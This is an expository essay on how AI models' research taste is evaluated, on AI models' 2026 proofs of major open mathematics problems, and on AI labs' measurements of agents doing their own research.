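Each test of a newer model needs a method or finding that the model has not seen. The SDPO trial no longer measures invention in a model that has seen the paper, and the personas paper is now public too. A shadow evaluation also needs authors who are willing to spend days grading the result.

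## Tests of judging and choosing research questions

In most of the tests so far, people supplied the question. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal measures only the choice of experiments on problems they had already picked. Choosing a question is harder to test than answering one. Anyone can check whether a program runs faster, but judging whether its author should have worked on something else requires knowing what the alternatives would have led to, which nobody observes.

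Experts cannot easily supply the missing answers, because they disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate research proposals. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they discussed their ratings in pairs, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% from misreading the text.

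Testers therefore use three substitutes for an answer key: experts' preferences, later citations, and what researchers went on to publish. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that these measure different things, so a model may do well on one and badly on another.

### What experts prefer

To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues looked for cases on which experts do agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 prompts, one of which asked what research would help when defences pass the standard tests but fail against new attacks. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% where researchers felt strongly confident, but not overall. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that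 other researchers agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, agreeing 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. No other model did clearly better than chance, not even Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on other tests.

The models failed partly because they often rewarded proposals for answering their prompts well, which has little to do with taste and which the instructions told them not to focus on. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, where this mistake matters less. The standard is also narrow, since the raters came from two organisations and had between six months and four years of experience. A model with better judgement than the raters would lose marks wherever it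 disagreed with them.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked models to come up with the questions too. In their test, SnyderBench, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic proposed studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and language models compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

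GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, new models learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident or rule causes similar people or places to be treated differently, and almost all of these models beat Snyder on design. The Chinese news report *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's win rate at 93%. The models' research questions did not improve as much. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on questions, and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons.

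This is what the execution hypothesis predicts, but the comparison was hard for the models. It used some of a leading scholar's most successful papers, many written decades ago, when more of the obvious questions were probably still open. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If they had chosen at random, every model would have won about 50% of the time, so disagreement alone cannot explain win rates well below that, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The graders were not told who wrote each question, so this could explain the result only if they could often tell which ones came from a person.

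### What researchers went on to publish

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers that people in the same areas published between January and August 2026, rather than using a panel. Their main result is that the models reached about 26% of the human level.

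That figure measures overlap between reference lists. For any two documents, the overlap is

sources that both cite ÷ sources that at least one cites

Suppose two papers cite 30 sources each and share 10. Together they cite 50, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A proposal that also cites 30 sources but shares only 3 with a paper has an overlap of 3 ÷ 57, or about 5%. Zhong and colleagues found the closest paper for each proposal and averaged the overlaps to get *a*, then found the closest proposal for each paper and averaged again to get *b*. The score is

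2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

which is high only if both averages are high. A model cannot do well by writing hundreds of proposals that all resemble one popular paper. The 2026 papers scored between 16% and 21% when compared with one another, and the models averaged about 26% of that level. The figure therefore does not mean that models anticipated 26% of the year's papers or that 26% of their proposals were good.

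Another score compared the ideas themselves. A language model checked whether a proposal and a paper shared the same problem, motivation, approach and plan, with more credit for rarer matches. The models reached 18% of the human level. Their proposals matched papers on the problem much more often than on the approach. For example, one 2026 paper dealt with the time large models lose fetching parts of their network from memory. Its method was to retrain the network to reuse recently loaded parts, while a proposal on the same problem left the network unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next.

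Zhong and colleagues conclude that models have less trouble finding the research community's directions than turning them into concrete approaches. This doesn't necessarily contradict SnyderBench, where the designs were strong and the questions weak, because the two tests measured different things. A design can be excellent without resembling anything people published. Human papers also rarely share an approach. In machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another 2026 paper and only 4% shared an approach. Relative to those rates, Meta's Llama 4 Scout did about equally badly on problems and approaches, so the conclusion holds for some models better than others. None of the six models tested was a leading model.

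A more basic reason to doubt that matching measures taste is that Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet human reviewers rated its proposals lowest. The two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four later ones reached 14%, even though they may have seen some of the 2026 papers.

Zhong and colleagues also asked whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that nobody had yet pursued. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them proposals and half human papers, without being told the source. On a 100-point scale of expected success, proposals that matched a paper scored 15 points below the human papers, and unmatched ones scored 26 points below. This suggests that most unmatched proposals were weaker ideas. However, the reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have lowered the proposals'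 scores. The human papers also described work that somebody had already completed.

Matches with later research can also come too easily. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, generated astronomy questions from papers published up to 2020 and checked whether later papers took them up. Later work engaged with 96% of the questions that a language model wrote directly, but also with 73% of questions made from random templates. It substantially answered only 15% of the model's questions and 11% of the random ones, compared with 39% of the questions from methods that first mapped the evidence in the earlier papers. Classifying these outcomes is partly a matter of opinion. Two people who did so independently had an agreement score of 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

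### Training a model to judge

Citations are easier to gather than expert judgements because there are millions of them and a program can count them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them as a verifiable reward for training a model to judge papers. They collected 720,341 pairs, with both papers from the same field and period but one cited far more than the other. The model read the titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct predictions.

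The table gives the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
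| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model did more than memorise which papers were famous, since it improved on later papers and in unseen fields. It also improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs about similar topics, so author fame and topic popularity cannot explain everything it learned.

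Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train another model to propose follow-up ideas. Three other language models, voting by majority, preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time, though nobody carried out any of the ideas. A model trained with a judge that had not learned from citations also beat the original 73.0% of the time, so most of the gain did not depend on that learning.

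Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used a reward closer to whether an idea works than to how popular it is. They took 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked models which method had scored higher on a given benchmark. Training on the correct answers raised an 8-billion-weight model's accuracy from 20% to 77%, again counting only answers that stayed the same when the order of the pair was switched. GPT-5 scored 61%. Versions trained by RL scored slightly lower than the one trained on correct answers.

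The skill carried over only partly. On benchmarks from other areas, such as speech and molecules, the same model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. On another team's collection of research ideas, the best RL version scored 67%, compared with 51% for an earlier system built on GPT-4.1.

Both papers support the research hypothesis's prediction that practice can improve judgement. Neither tested whether a model can choose a question from scratch. Mule and colleagues supplied the goal, so their model only had to predict which of two methods would work. Tong and colleagues' model chose between finished papers, whose abstracts usually include the findings, whereas a scientist has to choose a question before knowing what the research will find.

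### Rewarding fashion

A paper's citations depend partly on how many other people work on its topic. Suppose a competent paper is on a topic that 2,000 later papers address, and 2% of them cite it. A much more useful paper is on a topic that only 50 later papers address, and 40% of them cite it. The competent paper gets 40 citations and the more useful one gets 20, so a model trained to predict citations would be rewarded for choosing the competent one.

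One of Tong and colleagues' examples shows how this can happen. Their judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on synthetic data, and its reasons included the breadth of the topic, "citation momentum" and the fast turnover of data methods. These reasons are sensible for a forecast, but they are largely about what other researchers will do. Similarly, Mule and colleagues found that nearly all their models favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs, and one would justify a choice by calling a method more recent when the description gave no dates.

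Researchers are already starting to use such judges to evaluate other work. He-Yueya, Singh and Gao (2026), in *GIANTS*, trained a model to predict a paper's main insight from the earlier papers it built on. Part of their evidence that training improved the insights was that Tong and colleagues' judge preferred them to the untrained model's 68% of the time. If the judge favours fashionable topics, a model that learns to favour them too will appear to have better taste.

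*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored a model's research ideas by comparing them with later papers. The model had access to papers from before June 2023, and each idea earned points only if it closely resembled a paper from the next 30 months. It earned more if that paper had many citations or appeared at a leading conference. Among ideas from the version of the model that searched the literature, those that another language model rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang takes this to mean that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be right, since many of the low-scoring ideas were grand but vague. But the scoring would produce the same correlation if the rating model were good at recognising novelty, because an idea unlike any paper from those 30 months scores zero. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and considers it acceptable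 in a measure of research trends.

### Ideas that would fail all three tests

An idea that opens a field could score badly with experts, in early citation counts and in comparisons with papers published soon afterwards, because all three measure how well it fits what other people already want to do. Sutton and Barto's decision to study learning from reward went against the main approach of the time, so a panel of leading researchers could well have preferred something else. A search of the next eight months of papers would probably have found few matches, and most of the citations came decades later.

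A bad score does not imply that an idea is important, since nearly all ideas that score badly are bad. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would open a field, and 600 of the other 999 match nothing published later. If the important proposal also matches nothing, a person searching the 601 unmatched proposals would have to reject 600 to find it. The tests cannot identify it, so a model's low score could reflect either poor taste or very unusual taste, though poor taste is far more likely.

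Current judges are bad at scoring originality directly. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that language models rarely call an idea "not novel" and mostly give ratings at or just above the middle of the scale. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a judge rated a version with bolder claims as more novel, although the system that wrote it had no tools to check them. Human ratings have another problem. To get reliable labels, *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) kept only conference submissions whose reviewers agreed about their originality. That is reasonable for testing a judge, but it excludes the submissions that divided experts, which are perhaps the most likely to contain a founding idea.

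### What a fairer test would need

Historical ideas can test a model's judgment because their importance is now clear, but models have already encountered them in training. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could pick which of two rival explanations was a deep reinterpretation of the evidence, such as Einstein's theory rather than Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model was right 87% of the time when the text named the historical episode and 48% when the names were disguised. Guessing would give 50%. The test covered only five episodes, but it suggests that the model mostly remembered the answers.

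A model that has never seen the later history would avoid this problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on text up to that year and a set of questions about 2,344 dated events, used to check whether later knowledge has leaked in. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test with a cutoff of 1911. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) explains that the tester would withhold general relativity, supply earlier observations, and see whether the model invented similar principles. The same paper suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws, which no model could have read about. Both would be strong tests of inventing a theory but weaker tests of choosing a question, because the designer has already picked the problem, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

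The alternative is to score proposals against papers published after they were made. Mao has fixed a set of 200 astronomy questions from four generators, dated 17 August 2026, and will score them against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no current model can have seen. The raters will first need categories they can agree on, and four years may still be too short for a new field to develop.

Waiting also leaves the existing community to choose what to pursue, and nobody can find out whether an overlooked proposal was good until someone carries it out. A fairer test would mix proposals by people and models, pick some at random, including ones that experts disliked or disagreed about, and give them to equally capable teams. It would then track what other researchers did with the results for many years. It would count the best few outcomes as well as the average, since one new field can be worth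 more than hundreds of failures. Such a test would be expensive and could still miss rare successes by chance. If one proposal in 1,000 opens a field, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

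## What AI has done in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of invention than the research tests described above. Nobody knows the answers, so a model can't have memorised them, and able people have usually tried for years and failed. In 2026 AI models solved hundreds of these problems, including some of the most famous. These results are the strongest evidence so far that trained models can go beyond the solutions people already have.

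Some problems are listed as open only because their solutions were forgotten. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes one such case. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a model had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of Erdős's problems, solved four and found old solutions to nine more. The four results below are much less likely to have forgotten solutions, because specialists had followed each problem for decades.

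### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*. Shrinking the grid so that neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart gives more. Two points are then one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Most points now have 12 points one unit away instead of four, so the grid has almost 6*n* pairs.

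Distances that arise in even more ways raise the total further, so that it grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*¹⁺ᵟ once *n* was large enough.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The company described it as "an infinite family of examples that yield a polynomial improvement", as quoted by Alberto in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The number of pairs in these examples exceeds *n*¹⁺ᵟ for some fixed δ > 0, and their advantage over the grid grows with *n*.

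The grid was already linked to number theory, because counting a point's partners means counting the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares. The model used much more sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary integers. Nobody had successfully applied these tools to the problem before.

Nine leading mathematicians confirmed the proof and wrote a streamlined version. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, called it "a really impressive piece of work". Another, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Tsimerman has since taken a job at OpenAI and Gowers belongs to a group that advises it, but the case for the result's importance doesn't depend on their opinions, because other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

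Four mathematicians also used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. If you pair the members of {1, 2, 3, 4}, allowing a number to be paired with itself, you get 7 different sums and 9 different products. Erdős thought that at least one of these counts must grow quickly as sets get larger, but the four found sets of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than expected. People had therefore started to build on the model's idea, though this is still far from a new field.

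People supplied the question and the number theory. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Gowers acknowledged the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. On the five levels of research work, the solution was a combination of known methods, but one so surprising that it comes close to inventing a method for a set problem.

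### The Unique Games Conjecture

In one kind of problem, every point in a network needs a colour, and each link has a rule that fixes the colour at one end once you know the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it by trying each colour at one point and following the rules outwards. The task becomes much harder when even the best colouring breaks a few rules.

The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring obeys more than 1%. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has a fast algorithm. The conjecture matters because it implies that even a slight improvement on a standard approximation method is NP-hard for many other optimisation problems.

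On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. Her husband published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and builds it recursively.

Mathematicians in this area often encode a proposed solution with a great deal of repetition, so that a test can catch a false solution by reading only a few symbols. The long code, a standard choice, represents a colour by the answers to every possible yes/no question about it. With three colours, there are 2³ = 8 such questions. A noise test then checks whether the answers to slightly different questions usually agree. Moshkovitz said that the new code was neither the long code nor another known one, the short code.

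If she is right, the model invented a method for a set problem, the third of the five levels. But she was judging a paper she had seen for only a few hours and found almost impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results, and she suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. According to Aaronson, people seemed to have understood almost none of the 372 proofs so far.

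The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. This is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show which ideas are new. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were well known, and that OpenAI's papers failed to do this. A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes research showing that this happened with another OpenAI result, on fluid flow.

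Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta's reporting, which Torres summarises. People's main contributions were therefore the problems and the earlier research in the models' training data. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, so human experts were also making progress.

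### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* above 1 had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, you would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that, for numbers up to *n*, this difference never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

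The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from some trivial ones. An earlier AI proof had shown that the nontrivial zeros lie no more than 3/8 from that line.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. It also covers a family of related functions that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The work took about six weeks and needed much more human guidance than most of OpenAI's results. Alpöge wrote that he had directed the work towards combining two ideas he had seen succeed in a simplified setting, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

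The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a version of the hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. His argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at a point. For example, (*x* − 2)³ has multiplicity 3 at *x* = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it has multiplicity 10 at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most 100 solutions.

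Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes because it detects multiplicity by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, the chain needs about √*X* lifts, or about 1,000 when *X* is a million.

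*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. The chains of theta lifts, together with much other number theory, give an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with this limit, so there are none.
3. A known symmetry pairs each zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none to the left either.

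Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first step.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable proof, because the written version exceeded 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains how other people checked it. Lean's kernel, a small core program that tests every step against fixed logical rules, accepted the proof, as did four independently written kernels. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not a subtly altered version. Within a day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

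At that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. Experts could not make sense of the sketch in his four-page note, and one told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person".

Explanations of the proof have since begun to appear. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical language but does not yet prove them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines that also passed the checks, along with a longer one for human readers. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. Three days later, *What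 does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still described mathematicians as "trying to make sense of it".

The proof's original length is weak evidence of how original it is. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the original code. The rest built the necessary tools, many of them established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. Sernau's team then cut the whole proof to less than 1/200 of its original length, which suggests that much of the original code must have been clumsy.

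Early assessments suggest that the proof combines a vast amount of known theory with at least one new idea. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that it appeared to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If the chain of theta lifts is as new as Alpöge believes, solving the set problem required invention. But the research taste was partly human, since Alpöge chose the direction and recognised which setting to explore.

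### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they run AI models. The method taught in school needs *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on larger matrices divided into four blocks, so the number of multiplications rises sevenfold each time *n* doubles. This lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

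Researchers spent the next half-century lowering the exponent. They wanted to find its smallest possible value, which they call ω.

| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best human methods | About 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

Aaronson said the October algorithm used a completely different approach from its predecessors. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have a lower exponent, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had been confident that ω was 2.

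Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found this second result far more surprising than the first. Lowering the exponent takes only one good algorithm, but proving that it can go no lower requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. He had not expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

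Aaronson explains in his post why the result matters but not how the proof works, so it is too early to say how much of the method is new. He accepted the proof because of the companies' record. A few days earlier, he had noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several results without one had failed. The October algorithm seems to be an invention, and the lower bound may be an even greater one, though both answer questions that people had asked decades before.

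### Known methods in other proofs

Several other results show that new and old ideas can mix closely. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that extends a theorem of his own. The theorem concerns games whose players share entangled quantum particles. If the players win one game at most 90% of the time, their chance of winning all of *n* games played at once falls as *n* grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least polynomially, for instance in proportion to 1/*n*. He suspected but could not prove that it falls exponentially, as 0.9ⁿ does.

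OpenAI's proof started where Yuen's paper had stopped and went further with techniques that he thought specialists in other areas probably knew. It did not explain why anyone would think of its central step. Yuen could not tell whether there was a wider theory that would make the step obvious, or what else it might prove, so the model had solved his problem without giving him a method he could use on the next one.

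Two proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November have a similar mixture. They concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no arithmetic circuit of comparable size can calculate the permanent. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs of the conjecture seemed to use a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". The proofs may be similar because current models tend to produce the same ideas, or because there is only one accessible way to solve this problem.

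AI also contributed to several results about whether a smoothly flowing fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, Tao (2026) explained that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had extended two other mathematicians' approach with significant help from AI. The approach adds small, rapid ripples to a flow and lets the slower motion amplify them. Tao later said that the proof of another such result followed one of the paths experts had expected. These results are remarkable, but they are better evidence that AI can combine and extend known methods than that it can invent new ones.

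### Solving problems and building theories

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved or made substantial progress on ten open problems. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, cautioned that "Astra isn’t building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". He added that Astra had failed on other major problems. Later models have made this last point out of date, but the four cases above don't contradict his first, because people posed all four questions.

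Solving problems is only part of mathematics. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) lists other contributions, including choosing the problem, reformulating it, creating concepts and organising a theory. The right concepts can make a hard theorem easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls one of his best theorems "shockingly easy to prove", because the proof takes only a few pages once the preliminary ideas are in place. Verifiable rewards do not favour this kind of work, because they depend only on whether a proof is correct.

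The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", and it doesn't diminish the model's achievement in finding the argument. But understanding matters for opening a field, since people can only build on ideas they grasp. A community of AI models might be able to develop a field without human understanding.

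Tao (2026) worried that AI could even prevent some fields from growing. Before the first of the fluid results, he pointed out that the problem has little direct practical importance, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. It matters largely because people develop methods while trying to solve it, and an AI solution that nobody can learn from might remove their incentive to do so.

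Early signs suggest that AI proofs can also lead to new work. The clearest example is the follow-up to the unit distance result. Alpöge also wrote that he had recognised one of OpenAI's earlier arguments as a form of Stepanov's method without multiplicity, though he did not say that it gave him the idea for his own proof. The new code in the Unique Games proof might become the basis of a theory if people can understand why it works.

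It may become hard to tell who invented such theories. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI use, so models may already be suggesting definitions and conjectures that appear under human names. It is also much too early to judge whether any of them will last, because the unit distance result is less than seven months old.

### Invention, or search with a perfect checker

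One interpretation of this record is that solving such problems requires invention. Many of the world's best mathematicians had tried the standard methods and failed, so a model that only executed those methods faster should usually have failed too. Trying steps at random wouldn't work either, because a proof with 50 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. A model has to judge which steps are promising, which is a kind of research taste.

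The models also do not seem to need an enormous search. OpenAI said the tokens needed to solve its ten August problems would have cost about $2,000 in total. Alberto recounts that in July the public model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour. That month another model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and Tao thought it highly unlikely that the model had found its counterexample by brute force.

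The other reading is that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. Proofs can be checked perfectly, which makes large-scale training possible and also lets a company try many problems and announce the ones it solves. In May, a DeepMind team reported solving 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it had tried, or about 2.5%. Someone who heard only about the nine would have a very different impression of the model. Proofs also need no laboratory, and models are trained on a far wider range of mathematics than any person has read. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares that proof to AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison supports this reading as well as the first, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

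The two readings are partly compatible. A checker can confirm that a lemma, a smaller result used in a larger proof, is true, but not that it will be useful, so the model still has to choose what to prove next. Even if the research hypothesis is right about set problems, the model's ability to choose well might depend on practice with exact feedback and fail in subjects without it. The weaker results on open-ended AI research are consistent with this.

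Complete records of attempts would help to show how much the models search. A company could list in advance the problems it will try, then report every failure and the computing each attempt used. Researchers could also test judgement directly by having a model rank ten approaches to an open problem before it tries any of them. They could then give each approach the same amount of computing and see whether the highly ranked ones succeed more often. Repeating the experiment with a base model would show whether practice had improved the ranking. None of the famous results can show this, because nobody gave the problems to otherwise identical models with and without reinforcement learning.

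At the higher levels, models would have to choose the questions, so a fair test would again have to mix their proposals with people's and follow the results for years. Mathematics offers another test, because researchers can track what happens to the new objects in AI proofs. If the Unique Games code or the chains of theta lifts solve other problems, the models will have contributed methods of lasting use. If people instead replace them with shorter, conventional arguments, the proofs will look more like very powerful searches through mathematics that was already within reach.

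## What AI laboratories report about their own research

Most research at the leading AI companies is secret, but in autumn 2026 OpenAI published several measurements of its own work, and Anthropic let outside evaluators study how fast its models were improving. These records cover work the companies wanted done anyway, rather than problems set as a test.

### Tasks that researchers give to agents

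OpenAI's researchers now hand many of their daily tasks to agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates that in March 2026 the agents completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, and that by October they completed 46%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Inference code mostly calls for known methods, so these agents are still far from flawless execution.

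These are tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not a random sample of a research team's work. People soon learn which tasks an agent handles well, and if they delegate more of those, the success rate rises even if the agents have not improved. They may also start delegating harder tasks, which would lower the rate. OpenAI says that its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, so easier tasks probably don't fully explain the rise.

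OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, describes how the company judged earlier tasks. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can greatly change the success rate. If 37 of 100 tasks succeed, 43 fail and 20 are unclear, the success rate among the clear cases is 37 ÷ 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

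In the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, monitoring and technical help had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

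That share, which OpenAI measured in tokens, probably understates the agents' part in decisions, because dropping a project takes one sentence while building one takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also wrote that "people still set our research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue". In the same report, it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Such work is mostly execution, though a task lasting a few days may well require some invention.

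### METR's assessment of Anthropic

While OpenAI measured how its agents were working, METR studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

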